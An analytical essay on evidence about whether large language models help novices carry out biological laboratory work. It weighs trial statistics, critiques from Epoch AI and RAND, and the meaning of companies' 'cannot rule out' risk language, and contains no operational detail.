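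Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and described the benefit as modest.

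The interval includes 1, so the researchers can't rule out that LLMs gave no help. It also includes 2, so they can't rule out that LLMs doubled the chance of success. Someone could accurately quote the first result to reassure the public or the second to alarm it. The trial does suggest that a tripling is unlikely. "Cannot rule out" therefore means little unless the writer specifies how much help she has in mind.

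The models in this trial would have narrowly stayed within the 2.8 limit from Anthropic's planning study. But the comparison is loose, because Anthropic compared scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared how often people succeeded.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than "no significant difference" suggests. Hong and colleagues calculate that if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. A rough calculation from the number of people who finished suggests that the result was about 2.4 times as likely if LLMs had no effect as if they doubled the odds. An adviser who had put the chance of doubled odds at 30 percent, and otherwise expected no effect, should have lowered it to about 15 percent.

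She should lower it less if she counts partial progress. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Sixty-nine percent of the LLM group succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the LLM group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was statistically significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

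Some LLM users got little out of their models. Two-fifths never uploaded a picture, and those who used LLMs more did no better at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. An attacker might be more persistent or better at asking questions, but would have to get access to a fully equipped laboratory like the one the participants used. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models have improved since.

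A later analysis supports that warning. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the LLMs had often given them incorrect advice. Newer models gave more accurate advice. If wrong answers held the novices back, developers may already have removed part of the obstacle. But nobody has yet shown that wrong answers were the main obstacle, and more accurate advice doesn't guarantee better lab work.

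Other studies also suggest that AI helps more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which, on eight sets of digital tasks, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. It also cites two earlier studies, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, that found no significant benefit for planning an attack. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people did basic tasks. Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without it.

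The most recent trial instead tested whether releasing a new model would add to the existing danger. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, which is already available. Novices used one or the other to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and those with Beam scored lower. This is some evidence that releasing Beam would not add to the danger, though the trial was small and involved no laboratory work. But a model can pass this test and still be dangerous if the model it is compared with is dangerous.

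### Critics who disagree about the tests

Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the biology evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. They concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying its ASL-3 safeguards. Both conclusions can be true because a company needs much less evidence to justify a precaution than to show that a danger is real.

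Benchmarks can help rule out the possibility that a model would be useful to an attacker, but they can't establish that it would be. A model that does badly on a hard test of laboratory knowledge is unlikely to be of much use. A high score is ambiguous, because an attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. As models improved, they passed one benchmark after another, and companies lost their easiest way of ruling out danger without gaining a way to demonstrate it. This is partly why the phrase "cannot rule out" became more common.

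Researchers have since made harder tests, and models already do well on at least some of them. Leading models match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can use software to carry out biological tasks with several steps. In one demonstration, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions that a model wrote. If machines can take over more of the manual lab work, trials with novices may come to understate the danger.

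Ho and Berg also complain of secrecy. Anthropic published more than its rivals but did not explain where 2.8 and 5 came from or show how Deloitte had graded the plans. Some details could help an attacker, but others, such as the highest possible score, probably couldn't, and without them outsiders have to take the results on trust. Ho and Berg add that companies have a motive to test too little.

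Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the usual assessments understate the danger. They say safety testers rely too much on the idea that an attacker needs tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to put into words, and that a chatbot can't supply it. They contend that a model can describe in words what a determined person most needs to know, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical work. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

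The RAND paper concludes that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons." This is a positive claim, and the paper gives limited evidence for it. The bomb-maker's case shows that one determined person could succeed, but not how many others tried and failed. Models that give accurate answers to researchers who know what to ask may not give useful answers to a novice who doesn't. Few of Hong and colleagues' participants completed the core tasks, even though they had newer models than the three in the RAND paper.

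The RAND argument is stronger as a criticism of reassurance. If a company clears a model only because it assumes that novices lack practical skill, the clearance is only as reliable as that assumption. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn against relying on inexperience as protection. The trials partly support them. Far more people than expected managed the cell task in Active Site's laboratory, which researchers had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But the novices failed at the other tasks, which suggests that inexperience is still a barrier, even if bad advice from the models was partly to blame.

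### How readers turn the phrase into a number

Even a company that chooses its words carefully can't control how people read them. Harris and Corner (2011) found that people interpret expressions such as "unlikely" as meaning a higher probability when the outcome described is more severe. A reader may therefore take the same words to mean a higher probability for an epidemic than for a software fault. The experiments used ordinary probability words, so the size of the effect for "cannot rule out" is unknown.

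The phrase leaves more room for this than "unlikely" does, because it sets no upper limit. People also tend to assume that a company wouldn't mention a danger unless it thought the danger fairly probable. Of two ministers reading the same sentence, one may take "cannot rule out" to mean 5 percent and the other 50 percent. In Righetti's model, using these figures as the chance that AI gives the help he describes produces annual risks of about 0.19 and 0.58 percent.

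A worse mistake would be to take either figure as the probability of an attack. If ministers believed that probability was 50 percent a year, for example, they would impose even the broad restrictions on research. Readers would have inflated the risk by misreading the company's figure, even though the company itself had not inflated any estimate.

When a company says it "cannot rule out" a risk to explain its own safeguards, as Anthropic did in May 2025, it is lowering its threshold for acting. Others inflate the probability estimate when they use the phrase as evidence of the risk. For example, an analyst who cites Anthropic's decision to support the claim that "AI can now help novices make biological weapons" is treating a precaution as a finding.

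### What a clearer statement would contain

A company could prevent most of this by publishing the probability it based its decision on. For the 50-person groups in the earlier example, again with invented figures, it could write: "We think there is a 35 percent chance that this model doubles a novice's chance of success at the exercise. Before the trial, our estimate was 10 percent. Even if the model gave no help, a trial of this size would fail to rule out a doubling one time in five. We are adding safeguards because we would add them at any probability above 2 percent. We have not estimated the probability of an attack."

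A reader can disagree with any part of this statement. Someone who thinks the exercise was too easy can lower the 35 percent, and someone who thinks the safeguards are a nuisance can argue for a threshold above 2. The last sentence makes clear that ministers still need an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. The company should also date the statement and name the model it tested, since a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about a model from late 2026.

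Companies that believe they can't justify a figure as exact as 35 percent could give a range instead. Even "between 10 and 60 percent" would be more informative than "cannot rule out". Anthropic already does some of the necessary modeling. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 says that its best estimates of how test results translate into real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model". Publishing the model's overall result, without the details of any attack, would help an attacker very little.
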